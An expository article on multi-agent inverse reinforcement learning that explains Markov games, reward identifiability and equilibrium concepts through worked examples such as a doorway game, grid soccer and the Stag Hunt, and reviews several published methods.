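# Learning objectives from observed play in cooperative and competitive Markov games

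## Markov games, equilibrium and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from a record of an agent's actions, which reward it was pursuing. When several agents act in the same environment, this becomes a problem about games. For example, an observer might watch drivers at a junction or bidders in an auction and try to infer what each of them wants. The observer may be outside the game or one of the players. Rewards are harder to infer with several agents, mostly because each player's best action depends on what the others do, so an action that looks odd in isolation can be sensible given the others' actions.

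### Markov games

The usual model of such a situation is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game". *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) describes it as a combination of the Markov decision process, which has one player and many states, and the matrix game, which has many players and one state. At each step, the players see the current state $s$ and choose actions simultaneously. In a two-player game, player 1's action $a$ and player 2's action $b$, together with the state, determine the players' rewards, $R^1(s,a,b)$ and $R^2(s,a,b)$, and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ of each possible next state $s'$. Earlier history has no further influence, which is what "Markov" means here. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less.

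For example, suppose two delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. Each can go or wait. If exactly one goes, it gets through, the other follows, and the game is over. If both go, they bump into each other and back off to where they started. If both wait, they face the same choice again. The table gives robot 1's reward first, then robot 2's.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
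| Robot 1 goes | −2, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Robot 1 waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A policy is a player's rule giving the probability of each action in each state: $\mu(a\mid s)$ for robot 1, $\nu(b\mid s)$ for robot 2. A joint policy $\pi=(\mu,\nu)$ lists one for every player. The value of a joint policy to player $i$ is the discounted reward that the player can expect from state $s$ onwards,

$$V^i_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R^i(s_t,a_t,b_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

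and the action value $Q^i_\pi(s,a,b)$ is the same quantity when the first pair of actions is $(a,b)$ and play follows $\pi$ afterwards. Take $\gamma=0.9$. If robot 1 always goes and robot 2 always waits, the game ends at once with values 3 and 1. If both always go, they bump forever, and each has a value of $-2/(1-0.9)=-20$.

The rewards also determine the type of game. In a cooperative game every player has the same reward, $R^1=R^2$, as the robots would if each one's reward were the total number of deliveries. In a zero-sum game $R^1=-R^2$, so one player's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games have neither restriction. The doorway game is general-sum because a collision is bad for both robots, but each does better by going first.

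### Inferring the reward of a single agent

With one player, the game is a Markov decision process, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to find such a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the inverse problem of finding the reward from optimal behaviour. Economists had already been doing something very similar. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists labour economists who use job choices to infer what workers value, and health researchers who use treatment choices to infer how physicians weigh risk against benefit.

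One could instead copy the behaviour by fitting a policy to the recorded actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that copying needs no access to the environment, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward whose optimal policy in that environment imitates the expert. Having the reward is useful because one can recompute the best behaviour when circumstances change.

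Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, because many rewards fit it. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any record of behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also leaves the same policies optimal.

A less obvious source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state (zero for states where the task ends), and replace the reward with

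$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the reward may now depend on the next state as well. Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, the next contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. That number depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays put. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this with the forward problem in mind: engineers like to add hints to a reward to speed up learning, and some well-known bugs came from hints that did not have this form. For the inverse problem the same theorem is bad news, since it hands the observer one free number per state.

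Lu and colleagues extended the result to games, where each player $i$ can have its own $\Phi_i$ and the Nash equilibria (defined below) stay the same. They also proved a converse, that an added term which depends only on the current and next state but is not of this form changes the equilibria in some games. In the doorway game, if the contested doorway has a potential of 5 for both robots, going through first earns $3-5=-2$, following earns $-4$, a collision earns $-2.5$, and a step of mutual waiting earns $-0.5$. The robots behave exactly as before, because waiting forever earns $-0.5$ at every step, which adds up to $-5$. But an observer given these rewards would probably guess that the robots like waiting.

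(Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the task never ends. If it can end, the constant matters. Pay each robot 1 for every step spent at the door, and waiting forever is worth 10.)

How much remains open also depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that always takes an optimal action gives the observer only inequalities: the chosen action is at least as good as the rest, by an unknown margin. Suppose instead that the agent is noisy and takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$. The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature; it sets how closely choice tracks payoff. Then

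$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=\beta\,\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big),$$

and the frequency of each mistake measures how costly the mistake is. So imperfect agents are, oddly, more informative than perfect ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what is left over. If the observer knows $\beta$, a noisy policy fixes the reward up to potential shaping and up to any reshuffling of reward among possible next states that keeps the average the same. If $\beta$ is unknown, scale becomes ambiguous again, since doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ gives the same policy.

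A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, up to stated harmless changes.

### What a second player changes

Return to the two robots and hold robot 2's policy $\nu$ fixed. Robot 1 then faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which robot 2 is part of the scenery. The reward in that process is an average over what robot 2 might do,

$$\tilde R(s,a)=\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,R^1(s,a,b),$$

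and the transition probabilities $\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)$ are averages of the same kind.

Suppose robot 2 waits 80% of the time. Robot 1 then earns an average immediate reward of $0.2\times(-2)+0.8\times 3=2$ for going and 0.2 for waiting. Suppose a different robot 1 receives $-6$ instead of $-2$ for a collision and 4 instead of 3 for a clear run. Its average for going is $0.2\times(-6)+0.8\times 4$, which is also 2. The two robots face the same decision problem and will act alike, so watching them for longer won't distinguish them. Their behavior can differ only if robot 2 changes how often it waits. If robot 2 waits just half the time, going is worth 0.5 to the original robot and $-1$ to the other, while waiting is worth 0.5 to both, so the original is indifferent and the other should wait.

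So the observer sees traces of averages, never of the full payoff table. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact relation for players who choose noisily. With the noise written as an inverse temperature, it is

$$\tilde R(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer can estimate $\mu$ and $\tilde P$ from data. The function $V$ is unknown, and the two terms containing it amount to potential shaping with $\Phi=-V$. The equation therefore determines the averaged reward up to the ambiguity already present with a single agent, and the averaging adds further ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi attribute the extra difficulty to the fact that rewards are defined over joint actions, while a policy is defined only over one player's own actions. If two players have ten actions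 each, a state has a hundred payoffs per player, and the observer gets at best ten averages of them.

A single-agent precedent for this is discouraging. Skalse and colleagues studied rewards that depend on the next state, where the agent's behaviour reflects only the reward's average over next states. They showed that if one learns such a reward in one environment and uses it in another, the data put essentially no constraint on it wherever the transition probabilities differ. In a game, each player's environment includes the other players, so a change in their policies is enough to make it a different environment.

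### Equilibrium, regret and noisy choice

Unlike a single agent's behaviour, a player's behaviour can be optimal only given what the other players do, and game theory has several ways of making this precise. Here $\pi^i$ denotes the policy of player $i$, and $\pi^{-i}$ denotes the policies of all the other players.

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most, given the others' policies:

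$$V^i_{(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}(s)\ \ge\ V^i_{(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every alternative } \hat\pi^i.$$

If robot 2 waits 80% of the time, robot 1's best response is to always go. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies. The doorway game has three Nash equilibria. Robot 1 can go while robot 2 waits, with values of 3 and 1 respectively, the roles can be reversed, or each robot can go with probability one half. In the third equilibrium, each robot's value is only about 0.91 because they repeatedly collide or both wait.

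Correlated equilibrium allows for coordination from outside. Imagine a signal light above the door that flips a coin at each step and tells one robot to go and the other to wait. A robot told to wait knows that the other is about to go, and one told to go knows that the other will wait, so neither has a reason to disobey. Each now has a value of 2. In general, a correlated equilibrium is a distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions in each state such that, for every player $i$, every recommended action $a^i$ and every alternative $\hat a^i$,

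$$\sum_{a^{-i}}\sigma(a^i,a^{-i}\mid s)\,\big[Q^i(s,a^i,a^{-i})-Q^i(s,\hat a^i,a^{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for the actions of the others and $Q^i$ assumes that everyone follows the recommendations from the next step on. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players randomise independently.

Regret drops the requirement that play be at rest. It is how much more a player could have earned with the best alternative from a stated set, looking back over $T$ rounds of play:

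$$\mathrm{Reg}^i(T)=\max_{\hat\pi^i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^i_{(\hat\pi^i,\,\pi_t^{-i})}-V^i_{\pi_t}\Big].$$

Here the set consists of the fixed policies, and each value is taken from the starting state. Suppose the two robots meet every day and take turns going first. Robot 1 averages 2 a day, while the best fixed policy against the same partner would have averaged about 1.3, so Robot 1's regret is negative even though its policy alternates daily.

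The Nash gap of a joint policy is the largest gain that any one player could make by deviating from it:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\max_i\,\max_{\hat\pi^i}\Big[V^i_{(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}-V^i_\pi\Big].$$

The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. When both robots always wait, it is 3, which is what either would earn by going. When both always go, it is 21. Freihaut and Ramponi use the gap to judge policies computed from an inferred reward. In the single-agent setting, researchers can compare such a policy with the expert's by value, because all optimal policies have the same value, but two equilibria of the same game can have quite different values.

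Finally, noise. In a logit equilibrium, the usual form of what economists call quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of inverse temperature times expected payoff, and the expectation is correct about how noisily the others play:

$$\mu(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,Q^1(s,a,b)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,Q^1(s,a',b)\big)},$$

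with the mirror-image formula for $\nu$. At $\beta=0$ the players choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach exact best responses. One can read the noise in two ways. Either the player gets a private random bonus for each action that the observer cannot see, or it values unpredictability for its own sake and earns extra for the entropy (the randomness) of its policy. Kang proves, for a single agent and under the standard choice of distribution for the bonuses, that the two stories imply exactly the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions can separate them.

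Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy-regularised games because, they write, the regularisation leaves only one equilibrium. The doorway example shows that this is not true in general. If the robots care only about the current step and $\beta$ is below 2/3, the only logit equilibrium has each robot going half the time. At $\beta=2$ there are again three equilibria, and in one of them robot 1 goes with probability 0.997 and robot 2 with probability 0.003. Enough noise in the players' choices removes the other equilibria, but nearly rational players may not be noisy enough.

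### Non-stationarity and equilibrium selection

So far the players' policies have been fixed, but real players often learn as they play. Because each learner is part of the others' environment, a player's environment and its own policy both change over time, which is called non-stationarity. Suppose robot 2 goes from waiting 80% of the time to waiting 50% over a month. Robot 1's average reward for going falls from 2 to 0.5, although robot 1's preferences have not changed. An observer who pools the whole month's data, or who treats robot 2 as a fixed obstacle, may mistake the change in robot 1's behaviour for a change in its preferences. A learner can also act on out-of-date experience, in which case its action is not a best response to the other players' current policies.

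The same drift can help the observer recover the payoffs. Let $x$ be the payoff of a collision and $y$ that of a clear run. If the observer could measure robot 1's average payoff for going, before and after the drift, it would have two equations, $0.2x+0.8y=2$ and $0.5x+0.5y=0.5$. The only solution is $x=-2$ and $y=3$, which matches the true table.

Equilibrium selection is the question of which of a game's several equilibria the players end up playing. Knowing the reward perfectly is not enough to answer it. Two pairs of robots playing the doorway game with identical payoffs can settle into opposite conventions, and if each robot in a pair aims for the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they collide. In the inverse problem, the observer typically sees play from one equilibrium and knows nothing of the others, and a single observed equilibrium fits many different games. The problem is less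 severe in two-player zero-sum games because, as Lu and colleagues point out, all equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected payoff.

One response is to estimate the whole feasible reward set instead of looking for a single answer. This set contains all reward functions under which the observed play satisfies the observer's assumption about how the players choose. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) does this for matrix games to avoid an arbitrary choice among equilibria. The set may be too large to be useful, but estimating it would at least show the observer that.

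### The rationality assumption

Any such set, and any single reward picked from it, depends on a rationality assumption, which is the observer's stated model of how rewards produce behaviour. Suppose two robots each go exactly half the time and wait otherwise. An observer who assumes an exact Nash equilibrium concludes that going and waiting are equally good for each robot, while one who assumes the robots choose at random learns nothing about their rewards. The recorded play fits both assumptions, so neither observer can tell from it which is right. The rationality assumption is also unlikely to be exactly true because, as Skalse and colleagues remark, human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in precisely the way the formula prescribes.

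The cases below differ mainly in what they assume about the players. The players in grid soccer and the Stag Hunt are at an exact equilibrium. Drivers and advertisers need only have low regret. Simulated particles, pedestrians and the players of certain zero-sum games choose noisily, with an inverse temperature that the observer may or may not know. An assistant and the person it helps share one reward, which only the person knows at the start. In other cases, the players try to infer each other's goals during play, or are still following a learning rule when the observer starts watching.

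## Grid soccer: players assumed to play an exact equilibrium

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) introduced the problem of inferring several agents' rewards from their behaviour in *Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method infers a reward for each of several traffic signals from its uncoordinated behaviour, and a central controller then coordinates the signals by maximising a weighted sum of those rewards. The controller did significantly better than the expert behaviour it had learned from.

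Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, point out that this formulation contains no competing agents and no game theory. They study the opposite case, in which two players with exactly opposed interests play soccer on a small grid. They assume that both players follow an exact Nash equilibrium.

### What a mixed equilibrium reveals

A predictable soccer player is easy to stop, so players in equilibrium often randomise. Suppose an attacker near the goal can shoot or dribble, and a defender can block the shot or tackle. The table gives the probability of a goal, which is the attacker's payoff and the defender's loss.

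| | Defender blocks | Defender tackles |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker shoots | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attacker dribbles | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At the equilibrium, each player's mix makes the other indifferent between their two actions. If the attacker shoots with probability $p$, the defender concedes a goal with probability $0.1p+0.7(1-p)$ by blocking and $0.5p+0.3(1-p)$ by tackling. These are equal at $p=1/2$. If the attacker shot more often, the defender would always block, and the attacker would then do better to dribble. If the defender blocks with probability $q$, the attacker is indifferent when $0.1q+0.5(1-q)=0.7q+0.3(1-q)$, which gives $q=1/4$. At this equilibrium the attacker scores 40% of the time.

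The calculation of $p$ used only the defender's payoffs. This is easy to miss in a zero-sum game, where the defender's payoffs are the attacker's with the sign reversed. Suppose the attacker enjoys shooting and gets an extra 0.2 for every shot, while the defender's payoffs stay the same. The attacker still shoots half the time, because that still makes the defender indifferent, but the defender now blocks half the time instead of a quarter. An observer therefore can't tell whether this attacker likes shooting from how often it shoots, and has to look at how often the defender blocks.

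If the observer knows that the original game is zero-sum, the two mixes give two equations for four unknown payoffs. The solutions are the true payoff table multiplied by any number, with any constant added to every entry. The multiplier can be negative, because an attacker trying to miss, against a defender trying to let the ball in, would mix in exactly the same proportions. So the observer needs outside knowledge even to conclude that the attacker wants to score.

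### Equilibrium selection in zero-sum games

Equilibrium selection causes the observer much less trouble in zero-sum games. By the minimax theorem, a pair of mixed strategies $(\mu,\nu)$ is an equilibrium with value $v$ exactly when $\mu$ earns player 1 at least $v$ against every action of player 2, and $\nu$ holds player 1 to at most $v$ whatever player 1 does. Each condition involves only one player's strategy.

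Let $(\mu',\nu')$ be a second equilibrium with value $v'$. If $\mu$ plays against $\nu'$, player 1 earns at least $v$, because $\mu$ guarantees it, and at most $v'$, because $\nu'$ prevents player 1 from earning more. So $v\le v'$. Playing $\mu'$ against $\nu$ gives $v'\le v$, so the values are equal. The pair $(\mu,\nu')$ therefore meets both conditions and is also an equilibrium.

The players therefore don't have to agree on an equilibrium, and the observer doesn't need a theory of how they would. The conventions of the doorway game can't be mixed this way. Lin and colleagues note that for such games the observer would have to assume a selection rule, such as players choosing equilibria at random or favoring the more valuable ones, and that the rule assumed would affect the inferred rewards.

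### The Bayesian method

The observer knows the transition probabilities and the complete policies of both players, $\mu$ and $\nu$. Let $r$ be the list of player 1's rewards for every state and pair of actions. The observer has a Gaussian prior over $r$ with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The mean is a first guess at each reward, and the covariance describes which rewards the observer expects to vary together.

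The likelihood of the observed policies is 1 if they are the equilibrium for $r$ and 0 otherwise. The data therefore only rule rewards out, and the most probable of the remaining rewards is the one closest to the prior mean:

$$\min_r\ \tfrac12 (r-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-m)$$

subject to, in every state $s$,

$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,Q_\pi(s,a,b)\le V_\pi(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,Q_\pi(s,a,b)\ge V_\pi(s)\ \text{ for every } b.$$

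These are the two minimax conditions, with action values in place of one-shot payoffs. Because the policies are known, $Q_\pi$ and $V_\pi$ are linear in $r$, so the problem is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software can solve. The inequalities define the set of feasible rewards, and the prior determines which reward in that set is chosen.

Lin and colleagues assume that every reward of interest has a unique equilibrium, but the programme doesn't enforce this. A reward of zero fits any behaviour, so an observer whose prior mean is zero will get zero back. Players are also assumed to play an exact equilibrium, so an action that a player takes even 1% of the time must be just as good as its alternatives and can't be treated as a mistake.

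### What the soccer experiments found

The pitch has 4 × 5 squares. Each player can move in four directions or stand still, and the player with the ball can also shoot. If both players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. A shot succeeds with a probability that depends only on the shooter's square, from 1 at the opponent's goal down to 0 at the far end. There are 800 states, and the discount factor is 0.9. The observer has to infer where the goals are and how good each player's shots are. Since there are more than 20,000 unknown rewards and fewer than 10,000 inequalities, the inferred rewards depend heavily on the prior.

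Lin and colleagues tried three prior means. The weakest assigns 0.8 points for having the ball. The other two assign 0.5 for any shot and 1 for bringing the ball to the goal. The middle one places the goal somewhere along the correct edge of the pitch, and the strongest places it in exactly the right squares. They combined each mean with each of two covariances. One treats all rewards as independent. The other encodes two facts about soccer: a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands, and all actions other than shooting earn the same reward within a state. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the inferred success probabilities.

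| Prior mean | Independent rewards | Structured covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | 0.454 | 0.067 |
| Correct edge | 0.217 | 0.039 |
| Correct squares | 0.206 | 0.026 |

The possession prior amounts to guessing 0.8 for every shot, which gives an error of 0.49 before the observer sees any play. With independent rewards, knowing both players' equilibrium policies completely reduces the error only to 0.45. Guessing 0.5 for every shot would give a lower error, 0.31. With the structured covariance, knowing the same policies reduces the error to 0.07, presumably because what the observer learns about a shot in one state carries over to every other state with the shooter in the same place.

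Players also reveal little about options they never use. When players rarely lose the ball in collisions, both prefer to dribble, and the estimates of shooting skill get worse. At an exchange probability of 0.2, a player can dribble to the goal with probability at least 0.41, so it never shoots from squares where a shot scores with probability 0.3 or 0.1. The observer can conclude that those shots are worse than dribbling, but not by how much.

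In a second test, a new player C replaced A against B under different exchange probabilities. C computed a minimax policy from the inferred rewards, and B used the true ones. At an exchange probability of 0.4, C won between 49% and 50% of decided games with any of the three structured priors, about as many as with the true rewards. With independent rewards, it won 38% using either of the better means and none using the possession mean, probably because a player who values possession for its own sake has little incentive to give up the ball by scoring. A player choosing actions at random won 23%.

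Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, asked whether the game theory was necessary. Their single-agent method treats B as part of A's environment and infers A's reward averaged over B's actions. A then played with these rewards against a B who used rewards from the multi-agent method, with structured priors for both. B won every decided game with the possession mean and with the correct-squares mean, and between 62% and 77% of them with the correct-edge mean. The multi-agent rewards clearly did better. Strangely, A did worse with the best prior than with the middling one, and the paper doesn't explain why. The averaging probably accounts for part of A's disadvantage. If A's reward doesn't depend on what B does, A cannot tell that B's shots are worse for it than B's other actions.

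### Five assumptions for general-sum games

Outside zero-sum games, the observer has to assume which equilibrium the players chose. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) worked out five versions of this assumption in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*. The last column gives the normalised error of the inferred rewards in the first of two small grid games.

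| Assumed play | Defining property | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian joint strategy | Maximises the sum of both players' values | Bayesian | 0.0015 |
| Coordination equilibrium | Nash, and each player gets its highest possible payoff | Bayesian | 0.026 |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash, and a deviation by one player never hurts the other | Bayesian | (soccer) |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Highest total value of all correlated equilibria | Linear programme | 0.0013 |
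| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Highest total value of all Nash equilibria | Linear programme | 0 |

For the three Bayesian versions, the defining property becomes a set of linear inequalities on the rewards, and the rest of the method is the quadratic programme described above. Under the utilitarian joint strategy, the inequalities involve only the sum of the two players' rewards. Any division of that sum between the players fits the data equally well, so the prior alone determines the division.

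The utilitarian equilibria are harder, because the observed play must have a higher total value than other equilibria that the observer never sees. Lin and colleagues get around this by comparing it with the best joint action instead. Let $V(s)$ be the sum of the players' values, and let $y(s)$ be an upper bound on $V(s)$ and on the total value of every joint action in state $s$. Their linear programme maximises

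$$\sum_s \big[V(s)-\lambda\,(y(s)-V(s))\big]$$

minus a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries, subject to the inequalities for a correlated or Nash equilibrium. If the observed play comes close to the best available total, no other equilibrium can beat it by much. The first term is there because rewards of zero would otherwise be a perfect solution. As every term grows in proportion to the rewards, the observer must also limit their size.

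The paper claims that the three utilitarian solutions are always unique, but the doorway game is a counterexample. The total is 4 whichever robot goes first, so both conventions are utilitarian Nash equilibria, and only the total is unique. The doorway game has no adversarial or coordination equilibrium.

In the grid games, two agents walk to their goals, collide if they enter the same cell, and usually receive 1 for arriving. Lin and colleagues compared their new methods with a single-agent method and an earlier multi-agent method that assumes only a Nash equilibrium and fits one player at a time. In the first game, the single-agent method had errors of 0.06 to 0.41 and the earlier multi-agent method had errors of 0.09 to 0.10. The new methods were more accurate than both in every case. An error of exactly zero is suspicious, though, because potential shaping can change each player's reward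 without changing the equilibrium, so observed play alone could not have identified the rewards. Lin and colleagues credit strong prior information, policies that were exactly the assumed equilibrium, and tuning of the penalty coefficients. An observer who doesn't know the true rewards couldn't tune the coefficients against them.

They also tested what happens when the observer lacks part of the policy. In the first grid game, which has 72 states, they replaced the policies in some states with uniformly random choice. Doing this in one state raised the error from 0 to 0.05, and doing it in ten raised it to 0.12.

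The adversarial version used the soccer game again, but the observer no longer knew that the game was zero-sum. With a prior that used the correct-edge mean and structured covariance, a player using the inferred rewards won 24.9% of games against an opponent with the true rewards, lost 24.9%, and tied the rest. Dropping the zero-sum assumption therefore did little harm, at least with a good prior and when the true game was zero-sum.

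### Why inverting a game can be easier than solving it

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one. One might expect the inverse problem to be at least as hard. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, show that it often isn't. Let $\theta$ be the unknown parameters of the rewards and $\pi$ the observed joint policy. They solve

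$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat\pi}\ \sum_i\Big[V^i_{(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}(\theta)-V^i_\pi(\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else, as is the Nash gap, which takes the largest of these gains instead. If some $\theta$ makes the observed play an equilibrium, the solutions are exactly those $\theta$. The algorithm alternates between a small step in the deviations to increase the gains and a small step in the parameters to reduce them. At the end, it averages the parameters over all steps.

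This is easier than finding an equilibrium because the observed policies stay fixed. Finding each player's best deviation is then a single-agent problem, whereas in the search for an equilibrium, every change to one player's policy changes what is best for the others. Also, if the observed play is an equilibrium under two reward tables, it is an equilibrium under any weighted average of them, because the equilibrium conditions are linear in the rewards. An average of two equilibria, however, may not be an equilibrium. In the doorway game, the policies in which robot 1 goes 75% of the time and robot 2 goes 25% of the time are a weighted average of the two conventions, but robot 1 would do better to always go.

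For one-shot games with well-behaved payoffs, the number of steps needed to bring the gains within $\varepsilon$ of zero grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. For Markov games in which the algorithm has to estimate values by simulation, the bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, which is still polynomial, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about a thousand. Goktas and colleagues list the general-sum method of Lin, Adams and Beling as not running in polynomial time. That seems wrong if the observer knows the policies and transition probabilities, because the method then solves linear and convex quadratic programmes, which takes polynomial time.

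The problem becomes hard again when the observer has only samples of play, or aggregates such as market prices, and wants both rewards and an equilibrium that reproduces those observations. The algorithm must then search for an equilibrium, and Goktas and colleagues can guarantee only that it finds a point where small adjustments bring no improvement.

They generated 500 instances of each of several economic games and checked how often the algorithm recovered the true parameters. In markets where buyers treat goods as substitutes, it always recovered the buyers' budgets when those were the only unknowns. When the buyers' valuations were also unknown, it recovered the true parameters in only 12% of instances. The average total gain from deviating under the parameters it found was still only 0.012, so in most of these markets it had found wrong parameters that explained the observed play almost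 perfectly. In markets where buyers spend fixed shares of their budgets, it recovered the true parameters in 99.6% of instances.

They also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a game between resellers, who set prices, and consumers, who choose how much to buy. The model, fitted to hourly data, predicted prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. According to the paper, the test period begins in January 2018, but both models had trained on data up to December 2018, so part of the comparison was not a forecast. A good forecast also doesn't show that the inferred preferences are right, since nobody knows the true ones.

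## Stag Hunt: one observed equilibrium fits many games

Outside zero-sum games, Lin and colleagues arrived at a single reward by assuming a prior or a rule for equilibrium selection. Freihaut and Ramponi make neither assumption and study the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that remain possible. One of their examples is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which neither can catch alone, and a hare. The table gives hunter 1's payoff first.

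| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | A, A | C, B |
| Hunter 1: hare | B, C | D, D |

Take $A=3$, $D=1$ and $B=C=0$. The hunters do best if both hunt stag, but both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and in a third equilibrium each hunts stag a quarter of the time. (In the traditional story a hunter can catch a hare without help, so $B$ would be positive. Setting it to zero keeps the arithmetic simple.)

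A hunter's choice depends on two payoff differences. The first, $u=A-B$, is its gain from choosing stag over hare when its partner hunts stag. The second, $w=D-C$, is its gain from choosing hare over stag when its partner hunts hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, stag is the better choice when $qu>(1-q)w$. Here $u=3$ and $w=1$, so stag is better when $q>1/4$.

### What two stag hunters reveal

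Suppose the observer sees both hunters choose stag every time and assumes that this is a Nash equilibrium. The observer can then conclude only that $u\ge 0$ for each hunter. Neither hunter ever had a partner who hunted hare, so $w$ could have any value. Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that fit the observation, shown here next to the true one.

| Choices of hunters 1 and 2 | True game | Dominant-stag game | Tied game |
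|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the dominant-stag game, $u=2$ and $w=-1$. Hunting stag is better whatever the partner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag. The hunters no longer have a coordination problem. An observer who believed they were playing this game would expect a hunter to keep hunting stag after its partner had left to chase hares.

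In the tied game, $u=0$ and $w=-9$. The joint policy (stag, stag) is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare also earns 2. But (stag, hare) is now an equilibrium too, because hunter 1 would drop from −1 to −10 by switching and hunter 2 gets 2 either way. By symmetry, so is (hare, stag), and so is any joint policy in which at least one hunter always goes for the stag. If two players learned from these payoffs and settled on (stag, hare), they would both earn nothing in the true game, where hunter 2 could gain 3 by switching.

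The new equilibria depend on the exact tie. The pair (stag, hare) differs from the observed play only in hunter 2's action, so both can be equilibria only if hunter 2 is indifferent between them. An observer who assumed that each hunter strictly prefers its observed action would therefore exclude the tied game. If the hunters had a third option, such as fishing, this assumption would not rule out every new equilibrium. The observer would know nothing about the payoffs when one hunts hare and the other fishes, and that pair could be an equilibrium without any ties.

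### The feasible set for a pure equilibrium

The same reasoning works in every state of a Markov game. Let $a^*$ be the joint action that the players take in state $s$, with no randomness. A reward for player $i$ is feasible exactly when one can write it as

$$R^i(s,a)=V^i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^i(s')+\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=a^*,\\ -G^i(s,a) & \text{if only player } i \text{ departs from } a^*,\\ F^i(s,a) & \text{if any other player departs from } a^*,\end{cases}$$

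where $V^i$ is any function of the state, $G^i$ is never negative, and $F^i$ is completely free. The terms with $V^i$ are the potential shaping of the single-agent problem. $G^i$ is what the player would lose by deviating alone, which is all that the equilibrium condition is about.

The formula in Freihaut and Ramponi's paper omits $F^i$, which seems to be a mistake. Without $F^i$, a hunter's payoff at (stag, hare) would have to equal its payoff at (stag, stag), which would exclude both of their examples.

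Most of the reward is in $F^i$. With two players and ten actions each, ninety of a player's hundred payoffs in a state are free. With five players and four actions each, 1,020 of the 1,024 are free.

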